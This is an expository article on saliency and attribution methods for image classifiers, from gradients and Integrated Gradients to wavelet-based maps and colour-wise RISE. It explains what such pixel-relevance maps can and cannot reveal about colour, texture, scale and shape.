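# What pixel-relevance explanations such as saliency maps fail to show

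## How pixel-relevance maps are computed and read

A pixel-relevance map is an array of numbers that score how much each pixel of an image mattered when a machine-learning model classified the image. Software usually displays the numbers as colours laid over the photograph, with high scores bright or red. Researchers use the names saliency map, attribution map and heatmap interchangeably for such an array. The maps came into wide use after 2013. By then deep neural networks had become good at labelling photographs, but nobody could tell from the millions of numbers inside a network why a particular photograph got its label.

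An attribution method is the procedure that computes the scores. Dozens exist, and Sarpong and Commey argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that all of them depend on assumptions. Each has its own built-in definition of what makes a pixel "matter", which users rarely see.

### The classifier and the question

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a score S_c(x) for each class c. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green, blue). The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, often converts the scores into probabilities. Several attribution methods use the score before that step, since the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell.

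A pixel-relevance map shows how much each pixel of one image mattered to the score for one class, S_c(x). Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, distinguish this from the older statistical problem of feature selection, which identifies the inputs that matter on average over a training set. The map changes with the class. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show a photograph of several sheep in which a standard network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" was bright on the one black sheep, and the map for "sheep" was bright on the white ones.

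### Four pixels by hand

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, a linear classifier might give a grey image of four pixels the score S(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + 0·x₄, where a pixel value of 0 is black and 1 is white. The image in this example is x = (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0.8).

| Pixel | Value | Gradient (the weight) | Gradient × input | Contribution measured from a white image |
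|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.3 | −2.7 |

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets brighter, and in a linear model it is just the pixel's weight. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives how much that pixel added to the score. The four amounts sum to 1.3, which is exactly S(x), so they fully account for the decision. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as a main reason scientists like linear models.

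Even here, the columns differ on which pixel is most important. By gradient it is pixel 3. By gradient times input it is pixel 1, and pixel 3 scores zero because it is black and so has an input value of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, a map that multiplies by pixel values will never highlight the ball.

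A baseline is a reference image against which a method measures each pixel's contribution. Gradient times input implicitly uses a black baseline, and the last column uses an all-white one instead. The white image has a score of 4, and each pixel's contribution is its weight times its difference from white, so the contributions add up to 1.3 − 4 = −2.7. Pixel 3 now dominates the map and pixel 2's contribution has changed sign, even though the image and the classifier are the same.

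### Gradients in a deep network

A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make one of the first maps for deep classifiers. They wrote

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

where x₀ is the image under study. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, yields w in a single backward pass. For each pixel they took the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and kept the largest of the three. A high score therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. The map no longer contains the direction of that change, or the colour channel in which it would act.

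Samek and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a gradient shows what would make a picture more or less car-like rather than which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. The difference is greatest where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network unit that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1. It then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the network's only input comes out as irrelevant.

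Gradient maps are also noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that no person could tell apart, and they proposed SmoothGrad, which averages it over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here M_c is the gradient map and each g_k is a separate draw of random noise. *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and reports little visible gain beyond 50 copies. Its evidence is visual inspection of a random sample of 200 images, in which the smoothed maps looked more coherent than plain gradients. It acknowledges that the specks might accurately reflect how the network works, in which case smoothing would remove real information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some of the noisy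 copies fall outside the range of valid pixel values, so the averaging can also add noise.

### A path from a baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs the flat-region problem by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the image x. One can picture a black image that fades in, evenly, until it is the photograph. The score of pixel i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient during the fade:

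$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input network above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the change in input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise of the function. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to come within 5 percent of the integral.

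The scores always satisfy completeness: they add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

Completeness means that the pixel scores add up to the whole difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a model score near zero and conveys an absence of signal. For object recognition they use a black image, though they note that an image of pure noise would also qualify. Others use the average training image, a sample of real images or a blurred copy of the photograph. As in the table, the factor (x_i − x′_i) gives a pixel that equals its baseline value a score of zero, whatever the model does with it.

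Completeness does not determine the path either, since integrating along any smooth path from baseline to image gives complete scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that these paths keep the method's other main guarantees, except possibly that interchangeable inputs get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line also meets this last requirement. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supply replacement proofs from different sets of axioms. The case for the straight line is therefore reasonable if one accepts the axioms.

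### Relevance handed back layer by layer

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works without gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the class score at the output and hand it back, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. It is the method that later exposed a horse classifier's reliance on a watermark. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

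$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

R is the relevance of a single unit, and the last sum runs over the pixels. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. In the basic rule each unit k divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k^{(l+1)}$$

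where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik the weight of its connection to unit k. On the four-pixel classifier the output has relevance 1.3, it received 1.8, −0.5, 0 and 0, and it hands back precisely those numbers.

Bach and colleagues show that conservation alone guarantees very little. If the score of 1.3 were divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, pixel 1 would get about 1.02 and pixel 2 about 0.28. The total would still be right, but pixel 2, which lowered the score, would appear as evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues therefore present LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet.

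The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) breaks down when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel and the denominator approaches zero. One variant adds a small number ε to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance, so the total is no longer exactly conserved. Another restores exact conservation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticizes the need to tune these settings, or mix the rules, to suit each dataset. In plain ReLU networks, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), the basic rule reduces to something like gradient times input, with the same hidden reference at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps, and LRP returns different scores for the two. Whether that is a fault depends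 on whether one wants to explain the input-output behaviour or the computation.

### Coarse maps from the last layers

A convolutional network, the type behind most of this work, contains layers of pattern detectors that scan the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a small grid that records how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last of these layers and never goes back to the pixels. For each feature map Aᵏ it averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of the grid, which gives one weight per detector, and then it adds up the weighted maps:

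$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map never shows evidence against the class. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a 14-by-14 grid. Software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which is why the blobs in published figures look smooth. Although the maps are coarse, they differ clearly between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat, whereas some sharper methods produce nearly the same map for either animal.

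The sum over k combines the detectors' separate maps into one, with a single number per position. Before the sum, one could in principle ask what each detector detects.

### Hiding parts of the image

One can also leave the network's insides alone, cover part of the image and see what happens to the score. This is occlusion, and the literature usually credits it to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A patch moves across the photograph, the network classifies each covered version, and the relevance of a position is the drop:

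$$h_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with a patch over } p)$$

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once and at random. It multiplies the image by a mask M that keeps some regions and dims others to black, records the score, and repeats this N times. The relevance of a pixel is close to the average score over the trials in which the pixel was visible:

$$h_p \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

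where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The masks start as small grids of random zeros and ones, which the procedure enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random amount. Hiding single pixels independently would need far more trials, and tiny scattered changes can throw a network's score about for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses RISE as a neutral comparison for other methods, with 4,000 masks from 8 by 8 grids.

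Shapley values are the game-theoretic version of the same idea. Economists devised them to divide a joint profit fairly among partners; here the pixels are the partners and the score is the profit. Start with every pixel absent, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when pixel i arrives. The Shapley value of pixel i is the average of that change over all orders:

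$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

where P_i^π is the set of pixels that precede i in the order π, and v(P) is the score when only the pixels in P are present. These values are complete too, if "absent" means set to the baseline. They can still differ from Integrated Gradients. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, which holds the result down. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output stays at 0 until both have arrived. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, so practical versions sample a few or treat whole patches as single players.

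The formula also does not specify how v should handle absent pixels. One can replace them with reference values, which produces images unlike any in the training data, or with values that are probable given the visible pixels, which are hard to estimate. The two choices give different maps because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods, including occlusion, RISE and the Shapley family, by three decisions: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the feature's influence. Deletion tests, which grade finished maps, also require a decision about how to remove pixels.

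### Three readings of a bright pixel

A viewer who sees a bright pixel can take it in at least three ways:

- The output is sensitive to the pixel: a small change there would move the score. Gradient maps measure this.
- The pixel contributed to the score: some share of the output, compared with a baseline, is due to it. Integrated Gradients, LRP and Shapley values aim at this.
- The pixel contains information about the label: someone who knew its value could guess better what the picture shows.

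The first two readings differ for pixel 3 in the table, which has the steepest gradient but, measured from black, no contribution. The third reading concerns the data as well as the model. If pixel 4 were white in every training image of the class and black in every other, it would completely determine the label, yet its weight is 0 and every method above would score it 0. Conversely, pixel 1 contributes 1.8, but that calculation uses no labels. Covert and colleagues prove that removal-based methods can measure information under certain conditions, the main one being that the method fills in removed pixels according to the probabilities in the data. Painting them black does not generally meet that condition.

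Much of the later confusion about these maps comes from switching between the three readings without noticing. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a dog lying beside a book, which a network labelled "greyhound". The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book area. Most people would call the Grad-CAM map wrong because a book contains no information about dog breeds. That judgement applies the third reading to a method built on gradients, and the network may well have used the book. The chapter concedes that nobody knows whether it did, since there is no true map to compare against.

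Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is not due to error, because the methods compute different quantities but display them in the same way.

### Data aspects

All three readings still concern pixels, while a model can use properties of an image that no single pixel has. A data aspect is any property of the data that a model could use, whether or not it sits in one place. The kinds include:

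- an object or a part of one, such as a cat's pointed ears, or the grass under a cow;
- a colour, as with the black sheep that the network took for a cow;
- a texture, such as the stripes of a tiger cat;
- a size, for instance the width of a spot on the skin;
- the brightness or contrast of the picture as a whole;
- a relation between parts, say eggs and chopsticks appearing together in a bowl of soup;
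- an absence, such as the missing strokes on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8;
- a trace of image processing, such as the faint blocks left by file compression or the effects of resizing.

Sundararajan and colleagues close their paper by saying that they made progress on the relative importance of inputs but did not address the interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. A relevance map shows where the important pixels are. That is most of what a reader wants to know about the cat's ears, but for the sheep it leaves out the colour, and the brightness of the whole picture has no particular location.

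## Location without content: colour, texture, shape and scale

The Northern Flicker is a North American woodpecker with a long beak and usually a red patch on its nape or cheek. Suppose a network labels a photograph of one correctly, and the pixel-relevance map is bright on the bird's head. The network may have used the red patch, the outline of the beak or the pattern of the feathers. All of these are on the head, so a map with one number per pixel can look the same whichever one the network used.

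Researchers describe this as the difference between *where* a model's evidence is and *what* that evidence is. A network that relies on the red patch will probably fail on black-and-white photographs, and it may mislabel other birds with red heads. One that relies on the beak may fail when the bird faces the camera. Someone who sees the head highlighted on the map may wrongly assume that the network uses the same mark a birdwatcher would. Concept Relevance Propagation addresses this problem by drawing a separate map for each concept inside the network.

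The gradient has three values per pixel, which give the network's sensitivity to red, green and blue light, but the usual method keeps only the largest. Even keeping all three isn't enough to tell which colours the network uses. The edge of a dark beak against a white sky is a jump in all three channels, so a high value in the red channel doesn't mean that the network uses redness.

### Brightness or contrast

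An image of two pixels with brightness a and b, where 0 is black and 1 is white, is enough to show the problem. Classifier A computes (a + b)²/2, which grows with the total brightness. Classifier B computes (a − b)²/2, which grows with the contrast between the pixels. For a white pixel beside a black one (a = 1, b = 0), both classifiers return ½.

More light would affect the two scores in opposite ways. If the black pixel turned white too, A's score would rise to 2 and B's would drop to 0. Yet the pixel-relevance maps of the original image agree, and only the last two rows of this table separate the classifiers:

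| | Classifier A (brightness) | Classifier B (contrast) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient for a and b | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients for a and b, black baseline | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Drop in score when one hides a, then b | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Absolute gradient for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | (√2, 0) | (0, √2) |
| Integrated Gradients for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | (½, 0) | (0, ½) |

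The signed gradient is (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, so the two maps differ until the display takes absolute values. Integrated Gradients removes the difference when it multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's change from the baseline. On the path from black to the image, the average gradient is (½, ½) for A and (½, −½) for B. The first pixel changes by 1 and the second by 0, so both classifiers get (½, 0). Shapley values are also (½, 0) for both.

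A white baseline would happen to distinguish A from B, giving (0, −1½) for A and (0, ½) for B. But people who audit a model normally have one classifier and one map, and they could not infer from the values (0, ½) that contrast is involved.

The last two rows describe the same image by two other numbers, s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. No information is lost, since a = (s + d)/√2 and b = (s − d)/√2. In these coordinates, classifier A is s² and classifier B is d². The image has s = d ≈ 0.71, and Integrated Gradients gives A's whole score to s and B's whole score to d. The classifiers, image, baseline and attribution method are unchanged, but the scores now go to quantities that correspond to properties a person can name.

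### From two pixels to wavelets

The sum s and difference d of two pixels are their coefficients in the simplest wavelet transform, which uses the wavelet Alfréd Haar introduced in 1910. For a longer row, the transform takes the sum and difference of each neighbouring pair, sets the differences aside and repeats this on the sums.

A row of four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 forms two pairs. The differences within the pairs, divided by √2, are 0.28 and 0, and the sums, also divided by √2, are 0.85 and 0.28. Applying the same step to the two sums gives a difference of 0.4 and a sum of 0.8. Four coefficients then replace the four pixels: 0.8 for the overall brightness, 0.4 for the contrast between the left and right halves, 0.28 for the fine contrast at the left end and 0 for the flat right end.

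In general, a wavelet is a short wiggle ψ that averages to zero. A coefficient measures how well a stretched and shifted copy of it matches the signal g:

$$z_{j,k} = \int g(u)\,\psi_{j,k}(u)\,du, \qquad \psi_{j,k}(u) = 2^{j/2}\,\psi(2^{j}u - k)$$

The index j sets the width of the copy and k sets its position, so each wavelet coefficient has both a scale and a rough location. A Fourier transform also separates fine from coarse patterns, but its waves run across the whole picture, so a single Fourier coefficient does not indicate where a pattern is.

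On an image, each round produces a picture of averages with half the width and height, and three sets of details, one each for horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. The first round captures details 1 to 2 pixels wide, the second 2 to 4 and the third 4 to 8. Three rounds on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels leave a 28-by-28 picture of averages and nine sets of details. The inverse transform rebuilds the photograph exactly from the averages and details.

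### The gradient of a wavelet coefficient

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, carry standard attribution methods over to these coordinates. Their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) leaves the network as it is and measures how fast the class score changes with each coefficient. If z = W(x) is the wavelet transform of the image x, and W⁻¹ the inverse transform, the chain rule gives

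$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial z}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial W^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient. The second gives the change in each pixel when one coefficient changes. In practice, the software places the inverse transform in front of the network and extends backpropagation one step further, from the pixels to the coefficients, so the plain version needs only one backward pass.

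For an orthonormal wavelet such as Haar's, this amounts to taking the wavelet transform of the signed pixel gradient. In the two-pixel example, (1, −1) becomes (0, √2) up to sign. The plain WAM map therefore adds no information about the network beyond what is in the signed pixel gradient. Its advantage is that it combines neighbouring gradients before taking absolute values, so a pattern in the signs is kept as a scale and a direction.

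Of the two refined versions, the smoothed one adapts SmoothGrad and the integrated one adapts Integrated Gradients, with a baseline where all coefficients are zero. The integrated version's scores also satisfy completeness. Kasmi and colleagues prove this only for smooth wavelets and exclude Haar's. That restriction looks unnecessary, because the discrete inverse transform is a matrix multiplication, which is differentiable for any wavelet. The Haar attributions in the table above do add up to the full score.

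In the main example for WAM, a network recognises an elephant. A pixel map can mark the trunk and ears. The WAM map divides the importance of those same places among fine skin texture, medium-width contours and coarse edges, and it shows that the network needs hardly any fine detail from the background.

To profile each network as a whole, Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance at each scale and averaged the results over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. An ordinary network relied more on fine scales than did three networks given adversarial training, in which the training images include small disturbances designed to cause errors. Earlier research had reached the same result by filtering frequencies out of whole images.

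When Kasmi and colleagues reset a network's layers to their untrained values one after another, the integrated version of WAM changed less than the smoothed version. They explain that even random networks favour coarse scales. A finding that a model relies on coarse structure may therefore partly reflect the architecture rather than what the model learned. The difference between two networks' profiles is more informative than either profile alone.

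In another experiment, an optimisation removed as many wavelet coefficients as it could while keeping the network's prediction. It could remove up to 90 percent of them without lowering the class score. As it was pushed to remove more, the background disappeared first, then the colours and finally the shape of the object. Kasmi and colleagues take the remaining images as evidence that the network relies on texture, which agrees with earlier work on networks trained on ImageNet. A pixel mask over the object couldn't have supported that conclusion, because it would have kept or removed texture, colour and outline together.

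A WAM map shows only that the model is sensitive to a certain scale at a certain place, so the words "texture" and "edge" are interpretations. What that sensitivity means visually depends on the chosen wavelet. Haar wavelets respond to sharp jumps, the smoother Daubechies wavelets to gradual patterns and fine texture, and biorthogonal wavelets to curves and contours. Kasmi and colleagues report that changing the wavelet left two test scores for images identical to eight decimal places, and they conclude that the explanations do not depend on the choice. Such exact agreement is odd, since removing a Haar coefficient and removing a Daubechies coefficient leave different pictures.

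### Hiding scales and edges

Before WAM, several methods hid wavelet coefficients and recorded the effect on the score, much as occlusion does with patches of pixels. The closest forerunner is the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM) of Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*. It transforms the image, dims random parts of the transform, rebuilds the picture and runs the network on it. The importance of region k of the transform is its total Sobol index, which the method estimates as

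$$\hat S_{T_k} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[f(A_j) - f\big(C_j^{(k)}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here f(A_j) is the network's output under the random mask A_j, and C_j^{(k)} is the same mask with a new random value for region k only. V̂ is the variance of the output over all the masks. The index is high if changing region k's mask value often changes the output. It includes effects that region k has only in combination with other regions, but it does not identify those regions.

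In a photograph of a fox, a pixel map marks an ear and a hind leg as important. WCAM also shows the scales at which they matter. The ear matters both in details of 1 to 2 pixels, which Kasmi and colleagues identify as fur, and in details of 2 to 4 pixels, which trace its shape. The leg matters only at 4 to 8 pixels, as an overall form.

The method is slow. With the recommended 28-by-28 grid of regions and eight random designs, it must run the network 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 times for each image. Kasmi and colleagues name this amount of computation as the method's main limitation.

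*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, which affects methods that search for the smallest mask that keeps the prediction. If the mask is applied to pixels with no other constraint, it can create patterns that were not in the original picture. In one of the paper's examples, an unconstrained mask produced a new barn inside a photograph of a barn. Researchers therefore force such masks to be smooth, but a smooth mask can't separate overlapping patterns.

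Their method, ShearletX, puts the mask on shearlet coefficients instead. Shearlets are relatives of wavelets that are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of them can represent a long edge. The mask m maximises

$$\mathbb E_u\big[p_c(\tilde x_{m,u})\big] - \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lambda_2\lVert \hat x_m\rVert_1$$

where x̂_m is the picture that the kept coefficients produce by themselves, and x̃_{m,u} is the picture with random noise u in place of the rest. The first term rewards a high class probability p_c. The second penalises keeping many coefficients, and the third penalises leftover brightness in the picture. That last penalty is the main change from CartoonX, an earlier wavelet version whose explanations contained blurred areas that were hard to interpret. Kolek and colleagues prove that, for an idealised continuous image, masking shearlet coefficients cannot create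 new edges. In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, few false edges appeared.

ShearletX produces a sparse drawing instead of a heatmap. In an image of a child playing a harp, it kept the strings and frame but not the child, which suggests that the network can recognise a harp without a player. In an image of a football that a network had labelled as an iron, it left a shape that looked like an iron. The drawing also gives some information about colour. It kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, whereas colours that did not matter to the network could come out distorted. But ShearletX applies the same mask to all three colour channels, so it does not measure a colour's importance separately. It also takes about five times as long as a smooth pixel mask, and it does not rank the features it keeps.

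### What the test scores compare

Kasmi and colleagues compared WAM with pixel methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Their main tests are the insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. Insertion starts from an empty image, adds features in order of importance and records the average class probability along the way, so a high score is good. Deletion removes features from the full image in the same order, so a low score is good. They call the difference between the two faithfulness. A further test, μ-Fidelity, is the correlation between the summed importance of a random set of features and the drop in probability when those features go. These are the averages over the four networks:

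| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, smoothed | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

WAM has a large lead in faithfulness, but the tests add and remove wavelet coefficients for WAM and pixels for the other methods. A few coarse coefficients restore a blurred version of the whole photograph, while the same number of pixels may give only scattered dots. Some of the lead could therefore come from the units used to rebuild the picture, regardless of how well WAM ranks the features. WAM has no lead on μ-Fidelity.

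Kasmi and colleagues found a similar result for WCAM when they summed its scores over all scales, which turns the explanation back into an ordinary pixel map. On 100 photographs and a ResNet-50, a widely used network, μ-Fidelity fell from 0.191 to −0.037. The drop supports their view that the method's advantage comes from the wavelet coordinates, but it doesn't settle whether those coordinates describe the network's evidence better or merely make the test easier.

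One of WAM's tests, the pointing game, compares all the methods on equal terms. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on the object in question. On 1,456 photographs, the integrated version of WAM scored a hit between 59 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the network, and Grad-CAM between 44 and 53 percent. Including information about scale therefore does not seem to make WAM worse at locating objects. However, a map that points at the object scores a hit even when the network used something else.

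### Solar panels on French roofs

A model's failure shows most clearly why knowing the scale is useful in practice. Grid operators need to know how much solar power is installed on roofs, and registers are often incomplete, so researchers train networks to find the panels in aerial photographs. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, trained one on Google images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of panels it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1. They then tested it on images of the same installations from the French mapping agency IGN, at the same resolution. The F1 score fell to 0.46, and the network missed 68 percent of the panels.

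Two other tests narrowed down the cause. On Google images from outside France, the score stayed at 0.98. On sharper Google images, with 10 centimetres per pixel instead of 20, it fell only to 0.89. Most of the drop in score therefore came from differences in camera, processing and weather.

For false alarms, Grad-CAM highlighted objects such as a shade house with the colour and shape of a panel, or a grooved veranda roof, but it could not show which property had caused the error. For missed panels, it highlighted no particular place. Kasmi and colleagues used WCAM because scales in an aerial photograph correspond to distances on the ground. At 20 centimetres per pixel, details of 4 to 8 pixels are 0.8 to 1.6 metres wide, roughly the size of one solar module. In one example, the network had relied mainly on a grid pattern at this scale. The pattern was missing from the IGN picture, and the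 network no longer detected the panel.

They concluded that the network relied on noise at the finest scales, which another provider's images do not reproduce, and on coarse structure that transfers poorly. They then retrained it on blurred images, which contain little fine detail. This raised the F1 score on IGN pictures from 0.44 (the starting figure in this experiment) to 0.74, but the network raised a false alarm on 51 percent of the pictures without a panel. When they also deleted random wavelet coefficients during training, the F1 score was 0.58 and the false alarm rate was 13 percent. The best standard technique reached an F1 score of 0.51, and a network trained directly on IGN images reached 0.88.

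The retraining supports the diagnosis better than the maps do. If the maps explained the failures, the network's confidence should have shifted most for the pairs of pictures whose WCAM profiles differed most. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.19), which is compatible with no relation. A direct comparison of the two pictures' coarse content predicted the shift better, with a correlation of −0.41 between their similarity and the change in confidence. The wavelet maps suggested a cause that a pixel map could not have shown, and the experiments gave it some support, but the maps did not reliably account for individual errors.

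### One map per colour

Unlike these methods, MC-RISE treats colour as a property of its own. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) introduces it as a variant of RISE, which hides random regions of an image by dimming them to black. MC-RISE instead paints the regions in several colours and draws one map for each colour.

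The procedure starts from a coarse grid. Each cell has a fixed chance p of being painted, and a painted cell gets one of K colours at random. The software enlarges and shifts the grid as in RISE, blends the paint into the picture and runs the network. After many repetitions, the score for colour k at pixel λ is

$$S(\lambda, k) = \mathbb E\big[M \mid \lambda \text{ painted in colour } k\big] - \mathbb E\big[M \mid \lambda \text{ left unpainted}\big]$$

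where M is the network's confidence in the class. A positive value means that this colour at this spot raises the confidence, and a negative value that it lowers it.

The subtraction also fixes a weakness of RISE, whose maps have no natural zero. Hatakeyama and colleagues show one RISE map with values between 0.016 and 0.023 and another with values between 0.375 and 0.550, and viewers cannot tell from either range which pixels are irrelevant. With the subtraction, a pixel that never affects the output scores zero.

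For a photograph of a stop sign, ordinary RISE highlights the area around the word "STOP". MC-RISE produces five colour maps, and the red map is stronger than the others along the rim of the sign. If the Northern Flicker's head were bright only in the red map, that would be evidence that the model relied on the red patch rather than the beak.

A single map is ambiguous, so the maps have to be compared with each other. Paint covers texture and outlines as well as colour, so a drop in confidence under blue paint may only mean that some lettering has been hidden. Red paint hides the same lettering, and subtracting one map from the other at that spot cancels the unpainted term, leaving the effect of having red there rather than blue. A value near zero can mean either that the spot doesn't matter or that the paint matches the colour already there. The other maps are also near zero at that spot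 in the first case, but usually not in the second.

The method can identify only colours that are in the palette. Adding colours also requires more runs, because each cell shows a given colour in only p/K of the masks, where p is the fraction of cells painted and K is the number of colours. With five colours and half the cells painted, that is one run in ten.

### Size, style and the choice of coordinates

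A map of relevance over scales does not show which object sizes a network relied on. Suppose a network flags a spot on the skin because it is wide. If the spot has a sharp border and an even interior, its fine detail coefficients all lie along the border. A network that relied on the raggedness of the border would also depend on coefficients there. Width is the distance between opposite sides of the border, so it involves a relation between coefficients that no single score can express. Each scale also covers a doubling in size, so spots 5 and 7 pixels wide fall into the same one.

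Overall style is difficult for a similar reason. Doubling a photograph's contrast doubles every detail coefficient. A 224-by-224 image has almost 50,000 of these per colour channel after three rounds of the transform, and each would receive a small share of the importance if the network were sensitive to contrast. Summing by scale can show that fine detail as a whole mattered, as with the noise in the solar panel images, but not whether that detail was film grain, sharp focus or brushwork. StylEx avoids having to locate such properties in the picture by training an image generator to vary them one at a time.

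Each of these methods can separate only the properties that its coordinates represent separately. WCAM and ShearletX can separate fur from the outline of an ear, but they apply the same mask to every colour channel, so they can't separate red from blue. MC-RISE can separate colours but not texture from outline. Someone has to choose the wavelet or the palette before the analysis starts, and so has to guess what kind of property the network might use.

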